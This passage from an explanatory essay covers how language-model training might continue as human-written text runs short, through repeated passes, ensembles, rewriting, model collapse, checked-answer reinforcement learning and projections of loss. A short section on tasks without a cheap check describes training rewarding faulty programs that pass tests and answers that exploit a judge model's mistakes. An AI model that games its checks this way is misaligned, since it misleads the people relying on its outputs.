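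The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes because it doesn't account for overfitting. Models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law, and finds that further repetition does harm after a certain number of passes, which depends on the data.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by comparing models that repeated their text with models of the same size that read only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. With more passes, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached one half at about

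2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where D includes the repeated tokens. This comes to about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300, so a model that has a lot of text for its size can read it more often.

A larger model needs fewer passes over its training text only if the amount of text doesn't grow with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at about four. Showing each part of the text many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. Code tolerated fewer passes than books did.

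### Strong weight decay, ensembles and masking

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With weight decay, a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to memorise single passages.

Kim and colleagues tested how much this and other defences could achieve with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. At the usual weight decay, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

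Ensembles improved on this result. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, each starting from different random parameters and reading the text in a different order. The ensemble predicts the next token by averaging the scores its members give each candidate. This may help because each member picks up different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

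| Recipe | Loss with 200 million tokens | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolated limits. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much data.

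Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Most of this can be avoided by training a single model on text the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues mixed text from an ensemble of eight models with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one model of 300 million parameters on the mixture. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. When a single model generated the text instead, a new model of the same size, trained on the mixture, did better than the original.

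They also reported a 17.5-fold saving in data when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion scored 39.2%. Part of this saving comes from better settings, since the 73-billion-token run used the original ones. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

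In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues added masking to strong weight decay. At each step, their models predicted the next tokens of a passage twice, once from the normal text and once with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for a model to rely on having memorised the exact passage. The gain was equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much data.

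The same experiments showed that the Chinchilla law fails when models repeat a limited amount of text. Extra text reduced the loss of large models more than that of small ones, because the small ones couldn't make full use of the text they already had. The Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size and data, which imply that the reduction would be equal. Xu and colleagues proposed a formula that links model size and data, and its typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form.

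### Whether this works with trillions of tokens

Kim and colleagues tested their recipes on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Xu and colleagues on up to 400 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, about 20,000 times the most that Kim's team used. Kim's team fitted a curve of loss against data for each recipe. The curves had nearly the same exponent and floor, which implies the 5.17-fold saving would persist at any scale. But each curve has only four points, and for the better recipes those points are themselves extrapolated limits.

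A formula can fit such experiments closely and still fail at larger scales. For an infinitely large model without masking, the formula from Xu and colleagues becomes

loss = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

with U in billions of tokens. At 10 trillion tokens the loss would be about 1.0, which is far below the floor of about 1.9 in Kim's fits. At least one of these extrapolations must be badly wrong.

There are some reasons to expect repetition to work at least as well with more text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. Current models are also trained on a lot of text for their size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 13 passes before repeated tokens lose half their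 value, though they tested it only up to a ratio of 300.

The more elaborate recipes would run into a shortage of compute. If each of Kim's five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, the ensemble used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 11,000 times as much as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues used about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass when they looked for the lowest possible loss with 100 million tokens.

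Applying Kim's ensemble to 33 trillion tokens in the same proportions would take more than 10¹⁵ parameters and 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 18 times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Developers could use a milder version, but it would probably save less text. The ensemble had 35 parameters per token, so overfitting was a severe problem and there was a lot to gain by preventing it, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro has far fewer parameters than tokens.

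Even the full 5.17-fold saving in data would postpone a shortage by less than two years if training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters trained on only 100 million tokens. That would postpone the shortage by about two years and eight months, but would take even more compute.

### Rewriting existing text

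Rewriting gives a model the same facts in a different form. Another model can turn a web page into a clearer version, a table, or a list of questions and answers. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the synthetic data for Trinity Large included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text.

DatologyAI, which produced this data, describes an earlier version, BeyondWeb, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). A model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web text. Training was 7.7 times faster than with RedPajama and 2.7 times faster than with Nvidia's rewritten text. Some of the 7.7-fold speedup comes from better source text, because BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages. DatologyAI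 also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells this kind of data preparation.

The company also simulated a shortage by training models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in total:

| Training text | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens plus model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 20 billion different tokens | 46.2% |
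| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Rewritten text therefore beat twice as much ordinary text, but this doesn't show that the rewriting replaced missing knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges that the model used to write the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added facts from that training. The same is true of models that rewrite text. Many of the benchmarks also consist of questions, a format that is rare on the web and common in rewritten text.

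A large model seems unnecessary for rewriting text. DatologyAI saw little gain from using models with more than 3 billion parameters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for which a team led by Hugging Face generated over a trillion tokens, found no gain beyond 1 billion. Rewriting text as tables, maths problems, tutorials and lists of common questions worked best.

Rewritten text usually works better when mixed with ordinary text. Meta trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster than ordinary text, and textbook-style text did worse on many subjects. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%.

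Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, also counted the compute used for rewriting. Reading and rewriting a token takes about 4 FLOP per parameter of the rewriting model, while training on it takes 6 per parameter of the new model. If both models are the same size, rewriting adds two thirds to the compute needed for each rewritten token. When ordinary text was plentiful, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP for general web text. For mathematics and code it reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had trained on better examples of both than the source text contained.

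The 10²² FLOP model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that did the rewriting, even though the rewriting model was trained with about ten times as much compute. So the quality of the rewriting model doesn't set a strict upper limit on the model trained on its text. The 10²² FLOP model had 22 billion parameters and still gained from paraphrasing, although Tian Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models with more than 7 billion. Another study that Roberts and colleagues cite found that the gains from synthetic mathematical text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

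Their second experiment is better evidence about a real shortage, because the rewriting model had almost no outside knowledge. They trained a rewriting model on 5 billion tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by a stronger model. For models with 3 billion parameters, the loss got worse after three passes over the original text alone. Mixtures consistently did better than repetition, and the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap, since Kim's team found that 8 to 16 passes were best after they tuned weight decay.

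Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, went further by training the rewriting model alongside the new model. Whenever the new model stopped improving, they adjusted the rewriting model to produce text that was well written, faithful to its source and useful to the new model at that stage. They gave each new model a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of text. Their method did as well as simple repetition would with 5.2 times the data for a model with 400 million parameters, 3.7 times for 1.1 billion and 3.4 times for 2 billion.

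The two larger models scored slightly higher on average than models trained on fresh text throughout. But on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a passage, fresh text was better at every size. The rewriting model also began as an existing assistant that had learned from much more text, so its rewrites may have included some outside knowledge. The method closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text with the reward for faithfulness, but only 39% without it.

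### Efficiency gains from data and training methods

Choosing better text has probably saved more compute in recent years than improving the models has, at least in small training runs. An experiment from September 2026 compared the two by combining publicly known training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The experiment measured accuracy on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

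At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth 12.0 times the compute over six years, or 1.51 times a year. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7 times, or 1.24 times a year. Switching both together gave about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. The two kinds of improvement seem to overlap, since the total would be about 44 times if their gains multiplied.

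Earlier estimates put the total at about 3 times a year, or 729 times over six years. The experiment's small size may explain much of the gap. Many improvements keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that small runs don't have. The experiment also left out improvements that make models cheaper to use. But data selection may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too.

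A gain in compute efficiency doesn't necessarily make the stock of text last longer. Filtering discards most pages, so fewer tokens remain, though each is more useful for training. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from Common Crawl, and developers can improve a selection from a fixed collection only so far.

### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text can also make models worse. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and each new model trains on a million tokens written by the previous one. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given sample. Once it is missing, a model that only reproduces what it has read can't bring it back. Over many generations, rare words and facts disappear and the text becomes more uniform. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in Nature in 2024.

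*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can start a collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. It attributes collapse to finite samples, networks that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Weinan E divides a network's error into three similar parts, but in model collapse each generation of models passes its errors on to the next.

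The outcome depends mainly on whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out both cases for linear regression in 2024. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the original. If developers keep all earlier data and add to it, the newest batch makes up a smaller and smaller part of the total. Its contribution to the error shrinks as one over the square of the generation number:

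1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise proves that, for data that follows a bell curve, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data. It argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. Keeping earlier data also helps in experiments. When Yu and Xiong used only the latest batch of synthetic text, their method closed 57% of the gap to fresh text, compared with 79% when they kept earlier batches.

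Yet *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the other results, because the loss can stop falling without getting worse with every generation. If a fixed share of the text contains systematic errors, more text of the same kind removes random error but leaves the systematic part, so the loss levels off above the floor.

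Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean different things. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. In a shortage, that much natural data doesn't exist, so the choice is whether to add rewritten or generated text to the human text available. Adding carefully rewritten text has worked better than using the human text alone in the experiments so far.

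Developers can control the mix of human and synthetic text if they know which text people wrote. That is harder to tell for new web pages, because models now write a large share of them. Variety also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that relying on a few sources of synthetic text makes models more fragile. Even the text from Yu and Xiong's method was somewhat more predictable than its human sources.

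### Why rewriting adds no new facts

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what rewriting can achieve. If a rewritten text depends on the world only through its source, it can't contain more information about the world than the source does. Suppose a collection of text never mentions a certain mountain's height. A rewriting model trained only on that collection can leave the height out or make one up. A model trained on other text might supply the right figure, but the information would come from that other text.

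Rewriting can still help, because a network doesn't learn everything that its training text contains. After reading a sentence about who founded a company, it may be able to complete that sentence but not answer a question that starts from the company's name. Stating the fact in several ways makes it easier to learn. Spending compute on rewriting therefore helps the network learn more from the same text, but the gains should run out as it gets closer to learning everything the text contains.

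Checking a model's answers can add information that was in neither the text nor the model. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and a program test shows whether code gives the right output. A reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from either check, because the rules already determine the result. But a real model has limited time and often can't tell in advance whether its answer is right, so the check can teach it something. Measurements of the physical world would be informative even to a reasoner with unlimited time.

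### Practice with checked answers

The clearest early example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search program used this output to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had. AlphaZero played those moves, and the network then trained to imitate the search and predict the results of the games. The improved network made the next round of search stronger.

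AlphaZero generated its chess training data by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours. No person had to judge the results, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

Reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to language models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model R1 trained this way. The company gave a pre-trained model mathematics and coding problems without worked solutions. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a simple program checked the final result or ran the code. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

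This method still depends on human text, because the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, and pre-training on human text gives it that initial ability. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. When all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

A right-or-wrong verdict also provides very little information, at most one bit per attempt and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, and generating and training on it takes about as much compute as pre-training on 13,000 tokens of text, each of which gives the model a separate correction. But the verdict concerns something the model can't yet do reliably, while many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

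Models can also generate the problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations and trained on those first. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles for itself and checked its answers by running the code. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise got a larger reward the less often it succeeded, which kept the puzzles difficult but possible.

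Reinforcement learning has since produced many of the gains in leading models. In mathematics and programming, the limit is therefore increasingly the supply of compute and good problems rather than of human text.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Checks are less reliable outside games and formal proofs. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests accept all of these but also 1% of the faulty ones. About half of the accepted programs will then be faulty, and training will reward whatever helped them pass. A proof checker has a similar weakness, because it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

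No program can decide whether an essay, a legal argument or advice to a patient is good. Developers can ask people to judge, which is slow and expensive, or train a second model to imitate their judgements. The second model makes mistakes, and training on its judgements rewards answers that exploit those mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided using such a model when training R1-Zero.

In other fields a reliable check exists but takes too long. A forecast about the next ten years takes ten years to check, and more chips can't speed up a clinical trial that follows patients for five years.

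## What the combined growth buys in prediction error

The corrected Chinchilla formula can forecast prediction error from a growth rate for compute and a stock of text. The forecast covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, not practice with checked answers.

### One projection, step by step

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the formula is

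L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Halving the excess loss at the best split takes 7.34 times the parameters and 6.65 times the tokens, and therefore about 49 times the compute. The general rule is

excess loss ∝ C^(−0.178)

where 0.178 is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. If compute grows 5× a year, a 49-fold increase takes log 49 / log 5 years, which is 2.4. If it grows 2.5× a year, it takes 4.2 years.

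To follow the loss year by year, suppose a developer starts with 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. By the formula, limited data adds 0.0237 to the loss. The best network for that much text has 2.1 trillion parameters and takes 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and its limited size adds another 0.0249. The excess loss is therefore 0.049, and the total loss is 1.866.

| Years from the start | Excess loss, compute 5× a year | Tokens needed (trillions) | Excess loss, compute 2.5× a year | Tokens needed (trillions) |
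|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 33 | 0.049 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 72 | 0.041 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 158 | 0.035 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 347 | 0.030 | 126 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 761 | 0.025 | 197 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 1,667 | 0.021 | 308 |

The excess loss falls by 25% a year on the fast path and 15% on the slow one. The first halving needs about 220 trillion tokens and the second about 1,460 trillion. The effective stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, so it runs out within three years on the fast path and within five on the slow one.

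### When the text runs out

The 300 trillion figure counts repeated passes, and the amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. But Kim's team estimated that ensembles could get up to about five times as much value from each token, which would make the 300 trillion equivalent to up to about 1,500 trillion tokens.

| How developers use the text | Worth in tokens | Years until it runs out, compute 5× a year | Compute 2.5× a year | Excess loss then, compared with the start | Lowest it could go with unlimited compute |
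|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token once | 100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 | 67% | 32% |
| Ordinary repetition | 300 trillion | 2.8 | 4.9 | 45% | 22% |
| Five times more value from each token | 1,500 trillion | 4.9 | 8.5 | 25% | 12% |

Growth of 3% a year in the stock would add only one to four months to the middle row.

The last column is included because developers can keep enlarging the network after they run out of text. With 300 trillion tokens, a second halving would still be possible in theory, but it would take about ten times as much compute as it would with enough text. A third halving would mean reducing the excess loss to 12.5% of its starting value, which no amount of compute could achieve because the limited data alone would keep it at 22% or more.

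Even the second halving is doubtful in that case, because the network would need about 19 parameters for every token. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their fit because the losses were unexpectedly high, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. Those runs had the fewest tokens for their size, so the formula probably underestimates the loss of very large networks trained on limited text.

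In the bottom row, there is just enough text for two halvings, but the second takes a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Training ensembles would require even more compute.

### Assumptions that carry the result

The exponent for data matters most. Under the original Chinchilla fit, the first halving would need 376 trillion tokens, more than the whole effective stock. With the exponent of 1/3 that Liu and Gore proposed, it would need 264 trillion. If the exponent of 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured in two-layer networks also held for large ones, two halvings would need only 500 trillion. With the slow decline that Cagnetta and colleagues found on WikiText, the first halving would need about 4,500 trillion.

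The projection also goes far beyond the experiments behind it. Hoffmann's team trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and the first halving requires 440 times as many. In *Skaling*'s tests of distant extrapolation, the Chinchilla formula's error was three to seven times its error within the fitted range.

The floor is uncertain too, with a standard error of 0.03, while the entire excess loss at the start of the projection is 0.049. The projected percentages are therefore more informative than the losses, and nobody could tell from a measured loss of 1.87 how many halvings remain.

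The split between parameters and tokens is a safer assumption. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its recommendation held up. But developers often choose smaller networks than it recommends, such as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. If the formula applied to V4-Pro as it does to a dense model, V4-Pro's excess loss would be about 0.116, and a network of 2.1 trillion parameters trained on the same text could more than halve that. Developers who train small models on a lot of text can therefore still lower the loss by training larger models, which takes more compute but no more data.

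### Three arguments that the price is too high

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 research papers and compared the models' accuracy with the compute they used. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the power is 7 to 14, so halving the error rate could take from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute.

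They also calculated that, in theory, a network with more parameters than training examples needs at least four times the data to halve its average error. If the network grows in step with its data, it then needs at least 16 times (4 × 4) the compute. They thought that much more efficient methods might exist, because networks in practice needed far more than this minimum.

Under their more optimistic extrapolation, reducing ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion at 2020 prices. Reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's annual output. They didn't expect anyone to pay that much, and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

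According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has since grown about 10,000-fold, which is four of the five orders of magnitude needed for the 5% target. If the largest run at the end of 2025 used 10²⁷ FLOP, growth of 5× a year would add the fifth order of magnitude by mid-2027. Thompson and colleagues were right that costs would rise steeply, but they underestimated how much companies would pay. Their ImageNet forecast remains largely untested because the companies spent the money on language models.

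*The wall confronting large language models*, by the physicists Coveney and Succi (2025), makes a similar argument by comparing a language model's loss with the error of a scientific simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random samples, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation. For language models, the same reduction would take 10¹⁰ times the resources with a scaling exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, and 10²⁰ times with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute. They conclude that no reasonable amount of scaling could make these models reliable enough for science.

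Coveney and Succi admit that loss isn't quite an error in this sense. A slightly wrong prediction of the next word often has no consequences, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They use the comparison anyway because they expect the difference to disappear when models have to do quantitative work.

Toby Ord's version also relies on Kaplan's exponent, under which halving the loss takes a million times the compute. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the Chinchilla results look even worse. The curve of loss against compute flattens on logarithmic axes, so each improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict.

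### Whether exponential supply is a sufficient reply

The usual reply to all three arguments is that a large multiple is affordable if supply grows exponentially. The table below converts each price into years of growth in compute:

| Estimate | What has to halve | Compute needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum (Thompson and colleagues) | Average error | 16× | 1.7 | 3.0 |
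| Corrected Chinchilla fit (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Excess loss | 49× | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet (Thompson and colleagues) | Error rate | about 500× | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Exponent of 0.1 (Coveney and Succi) | Whole loss | about 1,000× | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Exponent of 0.05 (Ord) | Whole loss | 1 million× | 8.6 | 15.1 |

Under a power law, exponential growth halves the excess loss at regular intervals, even in the bottom row, so a small exponent alone doesn't mean that progress has to stop. But each halving removes less than the one before. On the fast path, the excess loss falls by 0.012 in the first year and by only 0.004 in the fifth.

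The reply also holds only if the growth lasts. The first halving fits within the stock of text and takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The second exceeds both the stock of text and the feasible compute, unless developers get much more from each token and build far larger data centres than expected. A tenfold reduction in excess loss, the goal in Coveney and Succi's example, would take about 400,000 times the compute under the corrected formula. That is far less than 10¹⁰ times, and compute growing 5× a year would reach it in eight years. But the reduction would also take about 18,000 trillion tokens, 60 times the effective stock.

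In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord also argues that the steady gains depend on exponential growth in inputs that can't continue. He expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 and thinks scaling might become about half as important for progress as it has been since 2020. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will keep holding, since companies could find the next step too expensive even if the laws hold. He also accepts that a new way of using compute could take over when an old one stops producing gains, as several overlapping technologies did for computer chips.

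Liu and Gore question whether text is a limit, because in their theory the loss depends on training time. They suggest that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further steps on the same text might do as well as steps on new text. If so, the excess loss could keep falling at the rates in the first table as long as compute grew. However, with 100 trillion distinct tokens, the second halving would take about 15 passes and the third nearly 100, even if every pass were as good as the first. In experiments, repeated tokens lost half their value after roughly five to ten passes, and models overfitted at 44 passes.

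### Whether better methods lower the price

Better algorithms and chips increase the effective compute each dollar buys, so progress could continue even if spending stopped growing. The post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.4. Together they multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. At that rate, and with enough text, the excess loss would halve every 2.7 years with flat spending, almost as fast as on the 5× path. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, as in the small-scale experiment on recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, halving the excess loss would take about 4.9 years.

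Ord argues that better algorithms only reduce the constant in front of the power law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mostly supports this, with one important exception. The paper starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

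They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77 times. By contrast, a transformer without the later improvements had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one.

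The switch to transformers made the curve steeper, but the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not. In their reconstruction, that switch and the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and both gains increase with compute. The networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. If they are right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from applying the same methods to larger training runs, and that part would slow if growth in compute slowed.

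Better methods also don't necessarily save text. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year but only make parameters more effective. On the 5× path, effective compute then grows 15× a year and the excess loss halves every 1.4 years, but the developer uses up 300 trillion tokens in 1.7 years instead of 2.8. In both cases, the excess loss has fallen by the same amount when the tokens run out. Only methods that get more from each token move a developer down a row in the scenario table.

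### Percentages of a loss that has a floor

Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each halving of the error "that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. His figure is for halving the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Halving only the part that a model could still remove takes 49 times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula. In Ord's example, the loss has already fallen from 6 to 3. Another halving would bring it to 1.5, which is below the formula's floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute would be enough. This comparison is rough because the two scaling laws are based on different text.

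The floor also explains the bend that Ord noticed in the Chinchilla curve. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a power law with a floor should curve on logarithmic axes.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the floor as a limit on reliability that no model can exceed with the context it has. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing context, and some comes from tasks with more than one acceptable answer. More parameters and training data reduce neither, but letting a model look up relevant documents could reduce the first.

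Coveney and Succi answered the objection about the floor in a later paper with Alex Hansen, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026). They accept that the loss may have a floor, which they call a "pedestal", and calculate a "running exponent", the percentage by which the whole loss falls for each 1% increase in resources. Even if the underlying exponent is 1/3, the running exponent drops below 0.1 once the floor makes up most of the loss. They conclude that the higher exponent is irrelevant for large models and that scaling remains unsustainable.

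The running exponent doesn't measure how much compute the remaining improvement would take. At the starting point of the projection, the running exponent for compute is about 0.0046, which implies that halving the whole loss would take 10⁶⁵ times the compute. But even a perfect predictor could reduce that loss by only 2.6%. The exponent is small because the model is already close to the floor, and it would be even smaller for a better model.

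Succi and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the floor. They use Sharma and Kaplan's formula for the exponent, 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the data, to conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions has an exponent below 0.1. If the function is rough, the exponent falls to 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth function and about 1/3 for the velocity in a turbulent fluid. This is a reasonable warning about applying language-model results to turbulence and other rough data. For text, the measured exponents of about 0.35 already include the effect of any roughness and imply 11 or 12 dimensions under the same formula.

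A floor can also make improvements look smaller than they are. In the projection, halving the excess loss reduces the total loss by only 1.3%, from 1.866 to 1.842. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use this flattening to argue that cheap models will catch up. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. With the paper's numbers, the gap in loss is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both models approach the same floor.

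All three, with two colleagues, later showed that this result depends on how progress is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. But the number of times the excess loss has halved has no upper limit, and on that measure the developer who spends more pulls further ahead every year. Two models can therefore become almost identical in total loss while the ratio between their excess losses keeps growing.

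## Whether lower error becomes ability, including on rare cases

In the projection, the first halving of the excess loss lowers the total loss by only 0.024. The effect a user would notice depends on which tokens improve. If every token improved equally, a correct token's probability would rise from, for example, 50% to 51%. If the whole improvement fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would drop by 2.4 and their probability would rise elevenfold, for example from 5% to 55%. In a worked solution, most tokens are easy to predict once the idea is clear, so the hard ones may include the step that decides whether the answer is right.

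The same average loss can result from improvements on different tokens, including tokens that nobody cares about, such as the random codes in web addresses. A fall in loss may therefore add no useful ability. Ability can also rise without any fall in loss on ordinary text, because reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than accurate prediction of what people write.

### Why long tasks magnify small improvements

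Many tasks fail if any one step is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the longest task, H, that a model completes with a success rate of s:

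H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

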